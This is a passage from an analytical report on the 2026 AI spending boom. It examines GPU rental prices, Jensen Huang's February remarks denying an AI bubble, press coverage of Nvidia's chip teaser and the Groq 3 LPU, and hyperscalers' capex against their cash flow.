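| February 2026 | $2.83 | $1.80–2.35 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

When Huang spoke at Davos, the composite price had hardly moved for half a year and contract prices had only begun to rise. Another firm, Silicon Data, measured a bigger change. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide to its figures, reports that H100 prices rose 10% between December and January, while prices for the A100 and the Blackwell-generation B200 stayed flat. If those figures are right, Huang's claim about two-generation-old chips was premature when he made it.

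It soon came true. Later in 2026, Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that A100, H100 and B200 prices had all risen 15–20% since January at neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. She also confirmed that the price of every chip had fallen in 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the typical price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

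The composite price probably stayed flat because of how providers price short-term rentals. SemiAnalysis explains that they set a fixed price for on-demand GPUs and rarely change it, so the number of GPUs in use varies instead. By February, on-demand H100s had sold out. The price is weak evidence of demand when no chips are available, so Huang's remark that GPUs were "incredibly hard" to rent was better evidence than the spot prices he cited. Most rental spending is on longer contracts, whose prices the two sides negotiate in private.

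List prices caught up later. In October 2026, IntuitionLabs checked providers' own price lists and found that Amazon had raised its price for reserved blocks of H100 time by 15% since August and that the provider Runpod had raised its price by 21%. However, advertised prices are higher than what customers pay. In the same month, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared the $2.74 transaction price with a median advertised price of $3.53.

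Rental prices fell for some older chips. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median advertised price for chips released from 2020 to 2023, including the A100 and H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60 between October 2024 and November 2026. For chips released before 2020, it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The medians use whichever offers are available each month, so changes in the mix of chips also affect them. Still, they suggest that the shortage did not stop the oldest chips from losing value.

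By late November 2026, the evidence had become mixed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, and Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, reported that SpaceX had cut its rents for Blackwell chips by nearly 30%. Yet the price indexes stayed high. CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial report, cites data from the firm Ornn showing that the hourly price of a B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in three months. Both accounts could be accurate, because posted prices often change only after the contract market has moved, as SemiAnalysis had warned in the spring.

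### What a shortage can and can't prove

Rising rents for a chip that is three or four years old are strong evidence that computing power is scarce. They also count against Burry's suggestion that chips last two or three years. SemiAnalysis found some customers renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, although Blackwell chips could do the same work more cheaply. It says that six months before, most observers had expected the price of older chips to keep falling steeply.

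*The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (Ornn Data, 2026) argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give older GPUs profitable work, which could keep them useful. Ornn estimates that the cheapest open-weight model of a given ability completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. A business that wants to spend less can rent old chips and run one. This demand could outlast the shortage, but it also puts pressure on the prices that OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, and their payments support much of the market for new chips.

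But a shortage can end, as the one in 2023 did. A cloud company that bought H100s late that year, when one-year contracts cost about $3 an hour, could expect $26,000 a year from each chip if it was never idle. Two years later, a new contract at $1.70 an hour brought in about $15,000 a year. Anyone who had used 2023 rents to predict the return on those chips would have greatly overestimated it. Huang's test would also have weakened his case in October 2025, when he was already denying that there was a bubble and one-year H100 contracts were at their lowest price in SemiAnalysis's figures.

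Rents can rise because supply falls short as well as because demand grows. According to SemiAnalysis, memory prices soared in January 2026, and server makers then raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new data centres as a result, which made existing chips scarcer. Part of the rise in rents therefore came from higher building costs, which make new data centres less profitable unless rents stay high. Rising rents also worsen the shortage for a while, because cloud companies hurry to buy more hardware. They must eventually find customers for all of it.

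High rents bring in income for chip owners but raise costs for the companies renting the chips. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rents rose during 2026 while token prices fell sharply, partly because of open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. He concludes that the industry was charging less than its costs and that the gap was widening.

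That does not follow from the two prices alone, because a GPU can produce more tokens an hour as software improves. For example, a company that rents a GPU for $3 an hour and sells the million tokens it produces in that hour for $5 makes a $2 profit. If the rent rises to $4 and the price of a million tokens falls to $3, the company loses $1 an hour. If better software then doubles the output to two million tokens an hour, the company takes in $6 and makes $2 an hour again.

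Phillips's evidence about customer spending is better. Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, which handles companies' expenses, told him that businesses were slowing their spending on AI, and that the heaviest users were slowing it fastest. Usage was still surging, but cheaper models could do much of the work. Companies that rent chips cannot keep paying rising rents indefinitely if their sales have stopped growing quickly, no matter how heavily the chips are used.

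### Whose money pays the rent

Huang told Fink that rents were rising because entrepreneurs were starting more AI companies and established companies were moving their research budgets to AI. He gave the example of the drugmaker Eli Lilly, which had once spent most of its research money on laboratories and now had an AI supercomputer.

A company like Eli Lilly is the best kind of customer for Huang's argument, because it pays for computing out of drug sales, which would continue even if investors lost interest in AI. An AI start-up may instead rent GPUs with money it has just raised. Its payments push up GPU rents just as much as Eli Lilly's would, but it could raise the money only because investors were optimistic about AI, and the test was supposed to check whether that optimism was justified. Rents would also rise in a bubble, because investors would be giving start-ups plenty of money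 to rent GPUs.

SemiAnalysis lists fundraising by Anthropic, OpenAI and newer AI laboratories among the causes of the shortage in early 2026. Some of the money came from Nvidia, which had invested $10 billion in Anthropic, according to IEEE ComSoc. Reuters' *Nvidia will consider investing in OpenAI IPO, CEO Huang tells CNBC* (2026) reports that Huang promised on 3 February to join OpenAI's next funding round. Rent that the two companies paid with Nvidia's money was not meaningfully independent demand, and what they paid with other investors' money, though independent of Nvidia, still depended on those investors' confidence.

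They also had a growing income from customers. SemiAnalysis puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $25 billion by March, nearly three times the figure at the end of December. This growth is the strongest sign that easy money was not the only cause of the early 2026 shortage, but it came after Huang had made his case. Some of Anthropic's customers were also investor-funded start-ups, so not all of its revenue was independent of investors. Nobody published a breakdown of GPU rents by the original source of the money, so the share independent of investors is unknown.

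A company with plenty of investors' money may also rent more than it needs. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis had heard of renters subletting parts of their GPU clusters because others were desperate for computing power. By December, the reason had changed, and brokers told The Information, for *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, that AI start-ups were quietly looking for tenants, apparently because they had committed to more servers than they could use, all of which would have counted as rented.

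## 14 February 2026: the interview in Santa Clara

Eight days after the CNBC interview, Huang again denied that there was a bubble, this time to a Korean newspaper and without mentioning rental prices. On 14 February, he had dinner with about 30 engineers from Nvidia and the South Korean memory maker SK hynix at 99 Chicken, a Korean fried chicken restaurant in Santa Clara, California. Kim In-yeop, the Korea Economic Daily's Silicon Valley correspondent, met him afterwards and asked for an unscheduled interview. According to Bloomingbit, Huang readily agreed and said, "Ask whatever you like."

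Huang had come to encourage the engineers, who were working on memory for Nvidia's next AI system. Wallstreetcn's *“This is difficult, but I believe in you”!* (2026) reports that he arrived at about 5:20 pm, stayed about two hours and went from table to table mixing drinks and making toasts. He told the engineers he knew their schedule was tight and urged them to deliver on time. Nine days earlier, he had eaten at the same restaurant with Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK hynix's parent group.

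It was past noon on Sunday in Seoul when the dinner ended, so the newspaper almost certainly did not publish the interview before 15 February. Bloomingbit's English version is undated, but Technetbook's *Jensen Huang NVIDIA AI Infrastructure Investment and SK Hynix HBM4 Partnership* (2026) covered Huang's remarks on 18 February, and Gizmochina (2026) followed a day later. The interview therefore came out between 15 and 18 February.

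### One reason for "no bubble"

In Bloomingbit's English version, Huang said, "There is no artificial intelligence (AI) bubble." His reason was that the world was only at "the starting point of the largest infrastructure project in human history", which he described as "worth tens of trillions of dollars".

Huang's only argument in the published interview is that the project is enormous and has barely begun. Over the previous three months he had cited his customers' cash flow, better advertising and the rental prices of old GPUs, but Kim's article includes none of these. Kim may have cut a longer answer, and an after-dinner chat is a poor setting for a full defence.

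The English quotations are probably not Huang's exact words. He presumably spoke English, Kim wrote for a Korean newspaper, and translators then turned the Korean back into English. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang teases reveal of 'a chip that will surprise the world'* quotes him as saying "We are just at the beginning" of the project, but it matches Bloomingbit on the denial and the "tens of trillions". Bloomingbit's headline puts "AI investment is still in its early stages" in quotation marks, but the article itself never quotes him saying this.

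Huang had said most of this before. He used the phrase "the largest infrastructure buildout in human history" at Davos in January, as quoted by Lichtenberg and Nolan, and again on CNBC, according to Asia Business Daily's *Different from the dot-com bubble...last year marked an inflection point for AI*. The "tens of trillions" may have been a rounder version of the $85 trillion he had mentioned to Fox Business. His denial was slightly blunter than the "nowhere near a bubble" of January.

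### Memory, new chips and a question about OpenAI

Huang spent more of the interview on memory than on the bubble. An AI chip can calculate only as fast as data reaches it, so Nvidia places high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips, right beside the GPU. The newest generation, HBM4, was meant for Vera Rubin, the system Nvidia planned to launch in the second half of 2026. Huang called Nvidia and SK hynix "one gigantic team" and said the engineers had worked "incredibly hard" on both products.

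Huang had practical reasons to be generous. According to Wallstreetcn, Nvidia wanted each stack of HBM4 to move more than 3 terabytes a second, and its speed requirements were over 30% higher than AMD's. A stack has 2,048 data lines, so each line must carry about 11.7 gigabits a second (11.7 × 2,048 ÷ 8 ≈ 3,000 gigabytes). SK hynix had reached that speed and expected to supply more than 55% of Nvidia's HBM that year, but it was still improving its samples and waiting for approval to ship in bulk. Samsung had shipped its first HBM4 to Nvidia on 12 February, two days before the dinner.

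Huang said of the rivalry between Samsung and SK hynix that great companies "will inevitably compete well," and added, "It's more worrying when there is no competition." Nvidia had an interest in that competition, because a second supplier keeps prices down and can help if the first is late. SK hynix took the threat from Samsung seriously. Chey went to Nvidia's conference in March, the first head of one of South Korea's four largest conglomerates to attend an event that Nvidia alone hosted. In Asia Business Daily's *Chairman Chey Attends Jensen Huang's Keynote Speech*, industry insiders attribute the visit to Samsung's lead.

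The dinner is modest evidence of demand, because a company that feared running out of customers would have had less reason to press a supplier to hurry. But Nvidia would have done the same if its customers were ordering too much, since it needed memory for whatever they had ordered.

Huang also promised "several new chips the world has never seen before" at GTC, Nvidia's yearly technology conference, which would open in San Jose on 16 March. A Bloomingbit subheading has him promising "chips that will astonish the world", while PC Gamer has "a chip that will surprise the world". Korean nouns often don't show whether they are singular or plural, which may explain the difference. He didn't name or describe the chips, but he said nothing was easy "because every technology is reaching its limits". *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says it will ‘surprise the world’*, in Tom's Guide, has him saying that all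 technologies "are at their limits".

He then said that Nvidia was investing in every part of the AI industry. Kim's article gives as examples the $20 billion Nvidia paid in December for technology and staff from Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, and an $860 million investment in Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is developing fusion power. The $860 million figure is probably wrong, because Commonwealth raised about that much in August 2025 from a large group of investors that included Nvidia.

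Kim also asked whether Nvidia would invest more in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Huang replied that AI was "not just models" but a whole industry, from energy up to applications, repeating his five-layer cake description. The article took this to mean that Nvidia would spread its money more widely. That may be reading too much into his reply, since Huang had promised 11 days earlier to join OpenAI's next funding round and may not have wanted to discuss an unfinished deal. Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s CEO to Unveil Chips the “World Has Never Seen Before”* joined this reply to the remark about investing across the industry and printed them as one quotation, so its readers could not tell that Huang had avoided a question.

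### Twenty trillion dollars by 2034

"Tens of trillions" should mean at least $20 trillion. At the 2026 rate of about $700 billion a year, spending that much on data centres would take almost 29 years, so Huang must have been counting on rapid growth. Nvidia had already predicted that the world would spend $3–4 trillion a year on AI infrastructure by 2030.

The table shows what that forecast implies if spending grows by the same percentage every year until 2030 and then stays level. Spending would have to grow 44% a year to reach $3 trillion and 55% a year to reach $4 trillion. All amounts are in trillions of dollars.

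| Year | Spending, lower forecast | Total so far | Spending, higher forecast | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2027 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 2028 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 2029 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| 2030 | 3.0 | 8.2 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| 2031 | 3.0 | 11.2 | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| 2032 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 4.0 | 18.0 |
| 2033 | 3.0 | 17.2 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| 2034 | 3.0 | 20.2 | 4.0 | 26.0 |

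The total passes $20 trillion in 2033 or 2034, which is when the build-out would end if it lasted the seven or eight more years that Huang had predicted on CNBC. His figures are therefore consistent, but they all come from Nvidia's own view of the future, so their agreement does little to confirm them. About half of the $20 trillion or more would have to come after 2030, the last year in Nvidia's forecast.

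The $85 trillion is harder to reach. If spending stayed level after 2030, the total over the 15 years to 2040 would be $38–50 trillion. To reach $85 trillion, the world would have to spend an average of about $7.6 trillion a year from 2031 to 2040, roughly double Nvidia's forecast for 2030. "Tens of trillions" could mean $20 trillion or $85 trillion, which is more than four times as much.

Huang apparently used "worth" to mean what the project would cost. A high cost doesn't show that the result will be valuable, and it raises the income the project has to earn. Once yearly spending levels off at $3–4 trillion, the buyers need about that much income every year, after running costs, to break even. That is about 3% of world output in 2025. Huang gave Kim no estimate of that income.

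### Being early

Even if Huang was right about the size of the project, the people who pay for its first stage could lose their money. Speculation in British railway shares peaked in 1845, when the country had fewer than 3,000 miles of railway. By 1914 it had about 20,000. A promoter who said in 1845 that Britain was starting the largest infrastructure project in its history would have been right, but railway shares lost more than half their value by 1850.

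Buying chips early can be a disadvantage, because they later have to compete with better ones. Suppose a company pays $100 million for chips that bring in $50 million in their first year, after running costs. If competition from newer chips cuts that income by 20% a year, the company collects $168 million over five years and makes a profit. If competition halves the income every year, the company collects only $97 million and loses money. The industry could still spend $20 trillion in either case.

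Huang's promise of new chips was in tension with his denial of a bubble, because the better the new chips were, the faster his customers' existing chips might lose value. His remark about technical limits was more reassuring to those customers, since old chips would stay competitive longer if progress slowed. But slower progress would give them less reason to keep buying from Nvidia.

Being early also doesn't make Nvidia's shares cheap. If investors already expect tens of trillions of dollars of spending, they may have paid for that growth in advance. The shares could then fall if the project went ahead but grew more slowly than investors had hoped.

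Huang's reason works better as a claim about timing. In a fast-growing market, demand soon catches up with companies that build too much. If they have built 50% more capacity than users need and demand doubles every year, users will need all of it within about seven months. If demand grows by only 10% a year, that will take more than four years, and many of the chips will be out of date by then. A surplus is therefore less dangerous early in a boom, provided the boom continues.

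There was also little sign of a surplus in February 2026. On-demand H100s had sold out, and Nvidia was still waiting for SK hynix to finish work on the memory for its next system. Memory shortages limited how much the hyperscalers could overbuild. Huang made this argument himself in July, saying that shortages were delaying the point at which supply would exceed demand (Fortune, 2026). If "there is no AI bubble" means that companies had not yet built more than their customers would use, the evidence from early 2026 mostly supports it.

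That does not mean they would stop in time. In the late 1990s, the internet was at an early stage and its traffic was roughly doubling every year, but telecoms companies still laid so much optical fibre that most of it sat unused for years. Many in the industry believed that traffic was doubling about every 100 days, which would multiply it by about 2,000 over three years. Doubling once a year multiplies it by eight. The companies were right that demand would grow quickly, but they built far too much because they overestimated the rate.

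A shortage makes such a mistake easier, because buyers who fear missing out may order more than they need, and demand then looks higher to suppliers than it is. A surplus could also cost more if it came later. Under Nvidia's forecast, a year of wasted spending in 2030 would cost four to six times as much as one in 2026.

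## February and March 2026: how the remark and the chip teaser were reported

The Korea Economic Daily put Huang's denial of a bubble in its headline and opening sentence, and mentioned his promise of new chips only in the last paragraph. Most English-language reports led with the chips, and several never mentioned the bubble.

### Where the denial appeared

PC Gamer spent half its article on what the chip might be before quoting the denial. It then mentioned that Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI had reportedly "stalled", which Bloomingbit's version of the interview left out. That detail gave readers a reason to wonder why Huang had dodged the question about OpenAI. *Jensen Huang squarely rebuts claims Nvidia is holding off on investing*, another Korea Economic Daily article, by Kang, quotes an unnamed industry source who thought Huang had to "scale back investment in OpenAI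 without stoking the AI bubble thesis". Huang denied that Nvidia was holding back, but if the source was right, it suited him to talk about the whole AI industry when Kim asked about OpenAI.

Six other reports covered the chips but left out the denial. Four came from computer hardware sites: HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Teases Mystery Chip That Will Surprise The World* (2026), Notebookcheck's *Major Nvidia announcement*, Zuhair's article for Wccftech, and Campbell's *Jensen Huang claims that Nvidia will “surprise the world”* (2026) for OC3D. The other two came from Tom's Guide, which covers consumer technology, and the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, which published Zhong's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says to unveil world surprising new chip*.

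Technetbook, a small technology blog, did open with the denial, but in garbled English. It reduced "tens of trillions" to "trillions", misspelled Groq as "Grok", the name of Elon Musk's chatbot, and put the start of the Rubin era in the second half of 2025, a year too early.

| Report | Denial of a bubble | Wording of the chip promise | Favoured guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomingbit | Headline and first sentence | "several new chips the world has never seen before" | None |
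| Technetbook | First paragraph | "world shocking surprises" | None |
| PC Gamer | Halfway down | "A chip that will surprise the world" | N1X, a PC processor, or something for Vera Rubin |
| HotHardware | Absent | "some new chips that the world has never seen before" | None of several |
| Zuhair | Absent | "several new chips the world has never seen before" | A Rubin variant or Feynman, the next generation |
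| Tom's Guide | Absent | Both "several new chips" and "a chip that will surprise the world" | Rubin or Feynman |
| Notebookcheck | Absent | Chips that "will surprise the world" | Rubin with HBM4 |
| Zhong | Absent | A "world-surprising" chip | A mature Rubin chip or a Feynman prototype |
| Campbell | Absent | Both, as direct quotations | A storage drive for AI |

The Korea Economic Daily is a financial newspaper, but no large English-language financial outlet seems to have reported the denial from this interview. This isn't certain, because a short newswire item would be easy to miss.

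### Why the chip travelled further

None of these outlets explained its choice, so their reasons can only be inferred. Financial journalists had probably heard the denial too often. Lichtenberg and Nolan had already written a Fortune article about it on 21 January, and Asia Business Daily's *Different from the dot-com bubble* reported that Huang had defended the spending on CNBC eight days before the dinner. Those earlier appearances had also given reporters more evidence to examine.

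The timing was poor too, because 14 February was a Saturday and American stock markets were closed the following Monday for a public holiday. Nvidia was also due to report its quarterly results on 25 February, when journalists would have new figures to ask about.

Hardware sites write for people who buy graphics cards and laptops, and the new chip might have been one their readers could own. PC Gamer's writer wished for a GPU within her budget. The teaser also gave a date but no product name, so a writer could fill an article with guesses without further reporting. Huang's claim about the bubble had no comparable date on which anyone could check it.

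Most of the outlets that covered the February interview specialised in hardware, so their focus on the chip teaser doesn't show that the public cared more about chips than about a bubble. Huang's denial had already made a Fortune headline in January, when it was newer and he was speaking at Davos.

### "A chip that will surprise the world"

Huang may never have said the words that made the interview famous. The closest match in Bloomingbit's text is a subheading in quotation marks, "At next month's GTC, we'll unveil chips that will astonish the world", and a similar phrase appears in the summary above the article. In the article itself, Huang says only that Nvidia has prepared several new chips.

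PC Gamer and Campbell both quote Huang as saying, "A chip that will surprise the world will be unveiled at GTC next month." The sentence closely matches the subheading, including its mentions of GTC and next month, which are absent from the quotation about several new chips. Most likely, somebody translated the Korean subheading separately and took it for Huang's exact words. Korean newspapers often put condensed paraphrases in quotation marks in headlines, and this one apparently did the same with the words about "early stages" in its main headline.

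It is unclear how the phrase entered English. Campbell credits Wccftech, but Zuhair's article for that site doesn't contain the sentence. Either Campbell also used another source or Wccftech later changed its text. HotHardware uses the phrase in its headline but not in its article. Telecom Live's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang promises a surprise next month* has "a chip that will surprise people". By 4 March, Asia Business Daily's *Spotlight on the Chip to be Unveiled at GTC 2026* had changed the promise to a "chip the world has never seen", which combines the two versions.

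The newspaper's English text attributes both promises to Huang, but only the one about several new chips appears in its account of what he told Kim. Even the Korean article could only show how Kim rendered the conversation, so without a recording, nobody outside the conversation can tell whether Huang made the other promise.

The difference matters because "several new chips" was quite an ordinary promise. An Nvidia data-centre system contains several kinds of chip, and according to Zuhair, Vera Rubin had six new ones when Nvidia showed it at the CES technology trade show in January. One chip that would surprise the world sounded more like a secret product, and HotHardware and Tom's Guide called it a "mystery" chip. Huang had also cited technical limits as a reason the work was hard, but Gizmochina reversed his meaning, reporting that the new hardware would "push current technology to its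 limits".

### What the press expected

Notebookcheck thought Rubin with HBM4 was the most plausible candidate, since Huang had just been praising the engineers working on its memory. But Nvidia had already shown Rubin, so it didn't fit the description of a chip the world had never seen. HotHardware and Zuhair suggested a new variant similar to the Rubin CPX, which Nvidia had announced earlier. HotHardware also considered networking chips and Rubin Ultra, a more powerful version already on Nvidia's published schedule.

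Others expected a first look at Feynman, the generation due to follow Rubin in 2028. TrendForce's *NVIDIA GTC 2026 in Focus* (2026) cited a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Feynman was the likely chip and that TSMC would make it with its advanced A16 process. Zhong said Feynman was expected to use silicon photonics, which carries data as light instead of electricity. Notebookcheck said many observers considered an early preview unlikely.

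PC Gamer and HotHardware both thought first of the N1X, a long-rumoured processor for Windows PCs. PC Gamer cited reports that it could launch by the end of March. HotHardware had doubts because Huang had been talking about memory for data centres, and Tom's Guide had heard that the N1X was delayed. Campbell made the most unusual guess, a solid-state drive for AI that could handle 100 million reads or writes a second. Nvidia was reportedly developing the drive with two memory makers, SK hynix and Kioxia.

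HotHardware came closest to predicting what Nvidia eventually showed. It connected Huang's remark about technologies reaching their limits with Groq, whose chips had an unusual design. Zuhair also thought of Groq, but expected Nvidia to build Groq's technology into Feynman.

### The Groq deal and the March keynote

Jonathan Ross, who had helped design Google's AI chips, founded Groq in 2016. The company specialised in inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer users. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay about $20 billion for Groq's technology and much of its senior staff, including Ross. Three months earlier, investors had valued the whole company at $6.9 billion.

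Formally, Nvidia bought a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired the people who knew it best, while Groq remained a separate company. Some reports, including Digital Today's, describe the deal as an acquisition. Bloomingbit's description, that Nvidia "brought in core technology and talent", is more accurate.

Huang presented the first product of the deal, the Groq 3, at GTC on 16 March. Roach (2026) reported in *Nvidia GTC 2026 keynote live blog* that Vera Rubin now had seven chips, up from six in January. The new one was Groq's "language processing unit", or LPU, which Nvidia would sell in a rack called the LPX. Digital Today reported that the LPX would work alongside GPU racks and go on sale in the second half of the year.

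Nvidia could hardly have designed and manufactured a chip in the three months since the deal, so Groq must have already done much of the work. Asia Business Daily's *Groq3 chip in production, shipping in Q3* (2026) reported that Samsung was making the chip with a 4-nanometre process. TSMC makes Rubin GPUs with a newer 3-nanometre process. After the keynote, Huang visited Samsung's booth and signed a wafer of Groq chips.

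Because of the dinner in Santa Clara, some people wrongly guessed that the chip would be built around the HBM4 that SK hynix's engineers were working on. The Groq 3 uses no HBM, and SK hynix's main rival manufactured it.

### How the Groq 3 differs from a GPU

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. To produce each token, the chips must read the model's weights (the billions of numbers it learned in training) and do a fairly small calculation with each one. When a single user is waiting, reading the weights usually takes longer than calculating with them, so the speed of the answer depends mainly on how fast the chips can read their memory.

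A Rubin GPU keeps the weights in 288 gigabytes of HBM, which it can read at about 22 terabytes a second. The Groq 3 uses SRAM, which is memory on the processor itself, and can read it at about 150 terabytes a second, nearly seven times as fast. But SRAM takes up a lot of space, so each chip holds only about half a gigabyte.

The table compares one GPU with a chain of Groq chips, both running a hypothetical model that has 100 gigabytes of weights and needs all of them for every token. Each Groq chip holds a small part of the model and passes its result to the next. The speeds are upper limits because they ignore the time needed for calculations and for moving data between chips.

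| | Rubin GPU | Groq 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed to hold the model | 1 | 200 |
| Time to read all the weights | 4.5 milliseconds | 0.67 milliseconds |
| Most tokens a second for one user | 220 | 1,500 |

The GPU compensates by serving many users at once. It can use each weight it reads in the calculations for 100 users, which raises its total output to as many as 22,000 tokens a second. Each user gets at most 220 tokens a second, and everyone waits longer as more users join because each conversation adds calculations and data. This is why Huang, in Roach's account, called low latency (a short wait for each user) and high throughput (a large total output) "enemies of each other".

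A GPU schedules its calculations as it runs, and may have to wait for data to arrive from memory. Groq's software plans every step before the program starts, down to the clock tick when each piece of data will move. This removes most of the waiting, but it suits only work that is predictable enough to plan. Running a finished language model is much more predictable than most of what GPUs do.

Nvidia's solution was to use both chips for the same answer. The GPUs read the user's prompt and keep track of the conversation, which needs a lot of memory, while the LPUs help produce each token. Engineers call this disaggregated inference. It is most useful for AI agents, which may have to finish one step before they can begin the next, so small delays add up over a long task.

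Nvidia said that adding Groq racks could increase its customers' revenue by up to ten times, according to Roach. That would require users to pay much more for fast answers than for slow ones. If a million tokens sell for $5 at normal speed and $20 at high speed, a provider can afford four times as much hardware for the fast service. If users will pay only $6, most of the extra chips would be wasted money. Nvidia's estimate therefore depends on demand at a high price, which sceptics of AI spending doubted.

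### Whether Nvidia kept the promise

Nvidia does not appear to have said which chips Huang had in mind in February. The Groq 3 is the best candidate because it was the only chip added to the system since January. It was not a complete surprise, though. Roach, writing for Tom's Hardware, notes that the site had learned of the Groq rack before the event.

Huang had promised "several" new chips, but only the Groq 3 clearly qualifies if he meant chips that Nvidia was ready to make. He also showed Nvidia's 88-core Vera processor in a rack of its own, but Vera had been among the six chips in January. He easily kept his promise if plans count, because he also set out plans for Feynman, which would include a new GPU, a new LPU and a general-purpose processor called Rosa.

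The guesses about Feynman were therefore partly right, though Nvidia still expected it in 2028. TrendForce (2026) reported that the plans included GPUs with stacked layers of chips and custom memory. Zuhair's idea of combining Feynman with Groq's technology also proved right, since the plans included an LPU.

The keynote included no new gaming card and no N1X. Huang did present DLSS 5, software that uses AI to make game graphics more realistic. RTX Spark, a chip for Windows PCs, followed around the start of June, according to Nvidia's *Seoul Purpose*. Herald Business (2026) reports that Huang said it would "completely reinvent the PC for the AI era". It was probably the product behind the N1X rumours, so the sites that guessed a PC chip in February may have been right about the product but expected it three months too early.

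Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), a report on the keynote, led with Huang's forecast of at least $1 trillion in revenue from Blackwell and Rubin chips through 2027. Huang also returned to rental prices. According to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026), he said that "the pricing of Ampere in the cloud is going up". Ampere is the A100's generation. He said Nvidia's GPUs have long useful lives partly because they can do many kinds of work.

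That reason applies less well to the Groq 3. Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026) suggested that some of Nvidia's GTC announcements might feel like a change in approach, but Huang disagreed. In November, he had presented the GPU's flexibility as protection for buyers in case agents disappointed. A company that buys LPUs has fewer alternatives if too few users will pay for faster answers.

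## February 2026: doubts about who was paying for the spending

By mid-February 2026, critics doubted that Nvidia's customers could keep paying for its chips, though few disputed that Nvidia could sell every chip it made. According to *Tech companies are spending an unprecedented $700 billion this year* (Oreskovic, 2026), five hyperscalers supplied more than half of Nvidia's revenue, and most of them planned to spend more in 2026 than the cash their businesses had generated in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rented much of the equipment, depended on investors, including Nvidia. Orders paid for with borrowed money add as much to a chipmaker's revenue as orders paid for out of profits, but they depend on lenders continuing to lend.

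### Spending plans and the cash to pay for them

Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in after paying its day-to-day costs. Subtracting capex leaves free cash flow, which a company can use for dividends, share buybacks or repaying debt. The table, in billions of dollars, uses figures from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* and the ranges that Alphabet and Meta announced. The last column uses the middle of each range.

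| Company | Operating cash flow, 2025 | Capex, 2025 | Capex plan, 2026 | Plan as share of 2025 cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 139.5 | 134.7 | About 200 | 143% |
| Alphabet | 164.7 | 91.5 | 175–185 | 109% |
| Meta | 115.8 | 72.2 | 115–135 | 108% |
| Microsoft | 160.5 | 118.0 | 140 or more | 87% |
| All four | 580.5 | 416.4 | About 645 | 111% |

Oracle was smaller but more stretched. Its capital expenditure (capex) was about $21 billion in the fiscal year to May 2025, roughly as much as its operating cash flow. Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026* (2026) reports that its new target was $50 billion. *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2026), from the credit research firm CreditSights, puts Oracle's capex at 86% of sales, compared with 25% at Amazon.

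The Microsoft figure is an estimate. R&D World's *The AI Capex Arms Race, 2026* (2026) notes that the company had published no plan for the full year, though it spent $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of $150 billion a year. Much of the disagreement over the total comes from different estimates for Microsoft and from whether Oracle is included. Angelo (2026) put the total at more than $630 billion for four companies, while Chalfin and Pugh expected about $750 billion for five, 67% more than in 2025.

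The plans surprised even professional analysts. They had expected Alphabet to spend $119.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Record Spending in Race to Win AI Customers* (2026), but it planned to spend about 50% more.

In November, Huang had said that hundreds of billions of dollars of this spending was "fully cash flow funded". That was a reasonable description of 2025, when the four largest companies spent 72% of their operating cash flow on capex and had $164 billion left. Their 2026 capex would exceed their 2025 operating cash flow by $65 billion. Amazon's operating cash flow rose 20% in 2025, and if all four companies matched that growth in 2026, they would generate almost $700 billion and have about $50 billion left after capex. That would not cover their usual dividends and buybacks, so they would have to cut those, use their savings or borrow.

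Amazon had the least spare cash for its planned spending. Amazon (2026) reported that its free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025. Its operating cash flow would have to grow by 43% in one year to cover the new spending plan. Platformonomics said that all four companies except Microsoft might spend more cash than they took in.

### Bonds, leases and guarantees

The hyperscalers had already begun to borrow. Amazon raised $15.7 billion of long-term debt in 2025, nearly all of it in the last three months, after raising none in 2024. Alphabet issued $24.8 billion of notes in November and sold another $20 billion of bonds in February, its largest dollar-denominated sale. Investors placed more than $100 billion of orders for the February bonds, according to Rivkin's *Alphabet Inc (GOOG:NASDAQ)* (2026).

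Alphabet had little need to borrow to stay solvent. MarketBeat gives its long-term debt at the end of 2025 as $46.5 billion, against $126.8 billion in cash and securities that it could quickly sell. Meta also had more cash and securities than long-term debt. Investors still wanted hyperscalers' bonds, but at higher interest rates. Fortune (2026) reports that the spreads on these bonds, the extra interest the companies pay compared with the government, had reached a three-year high.

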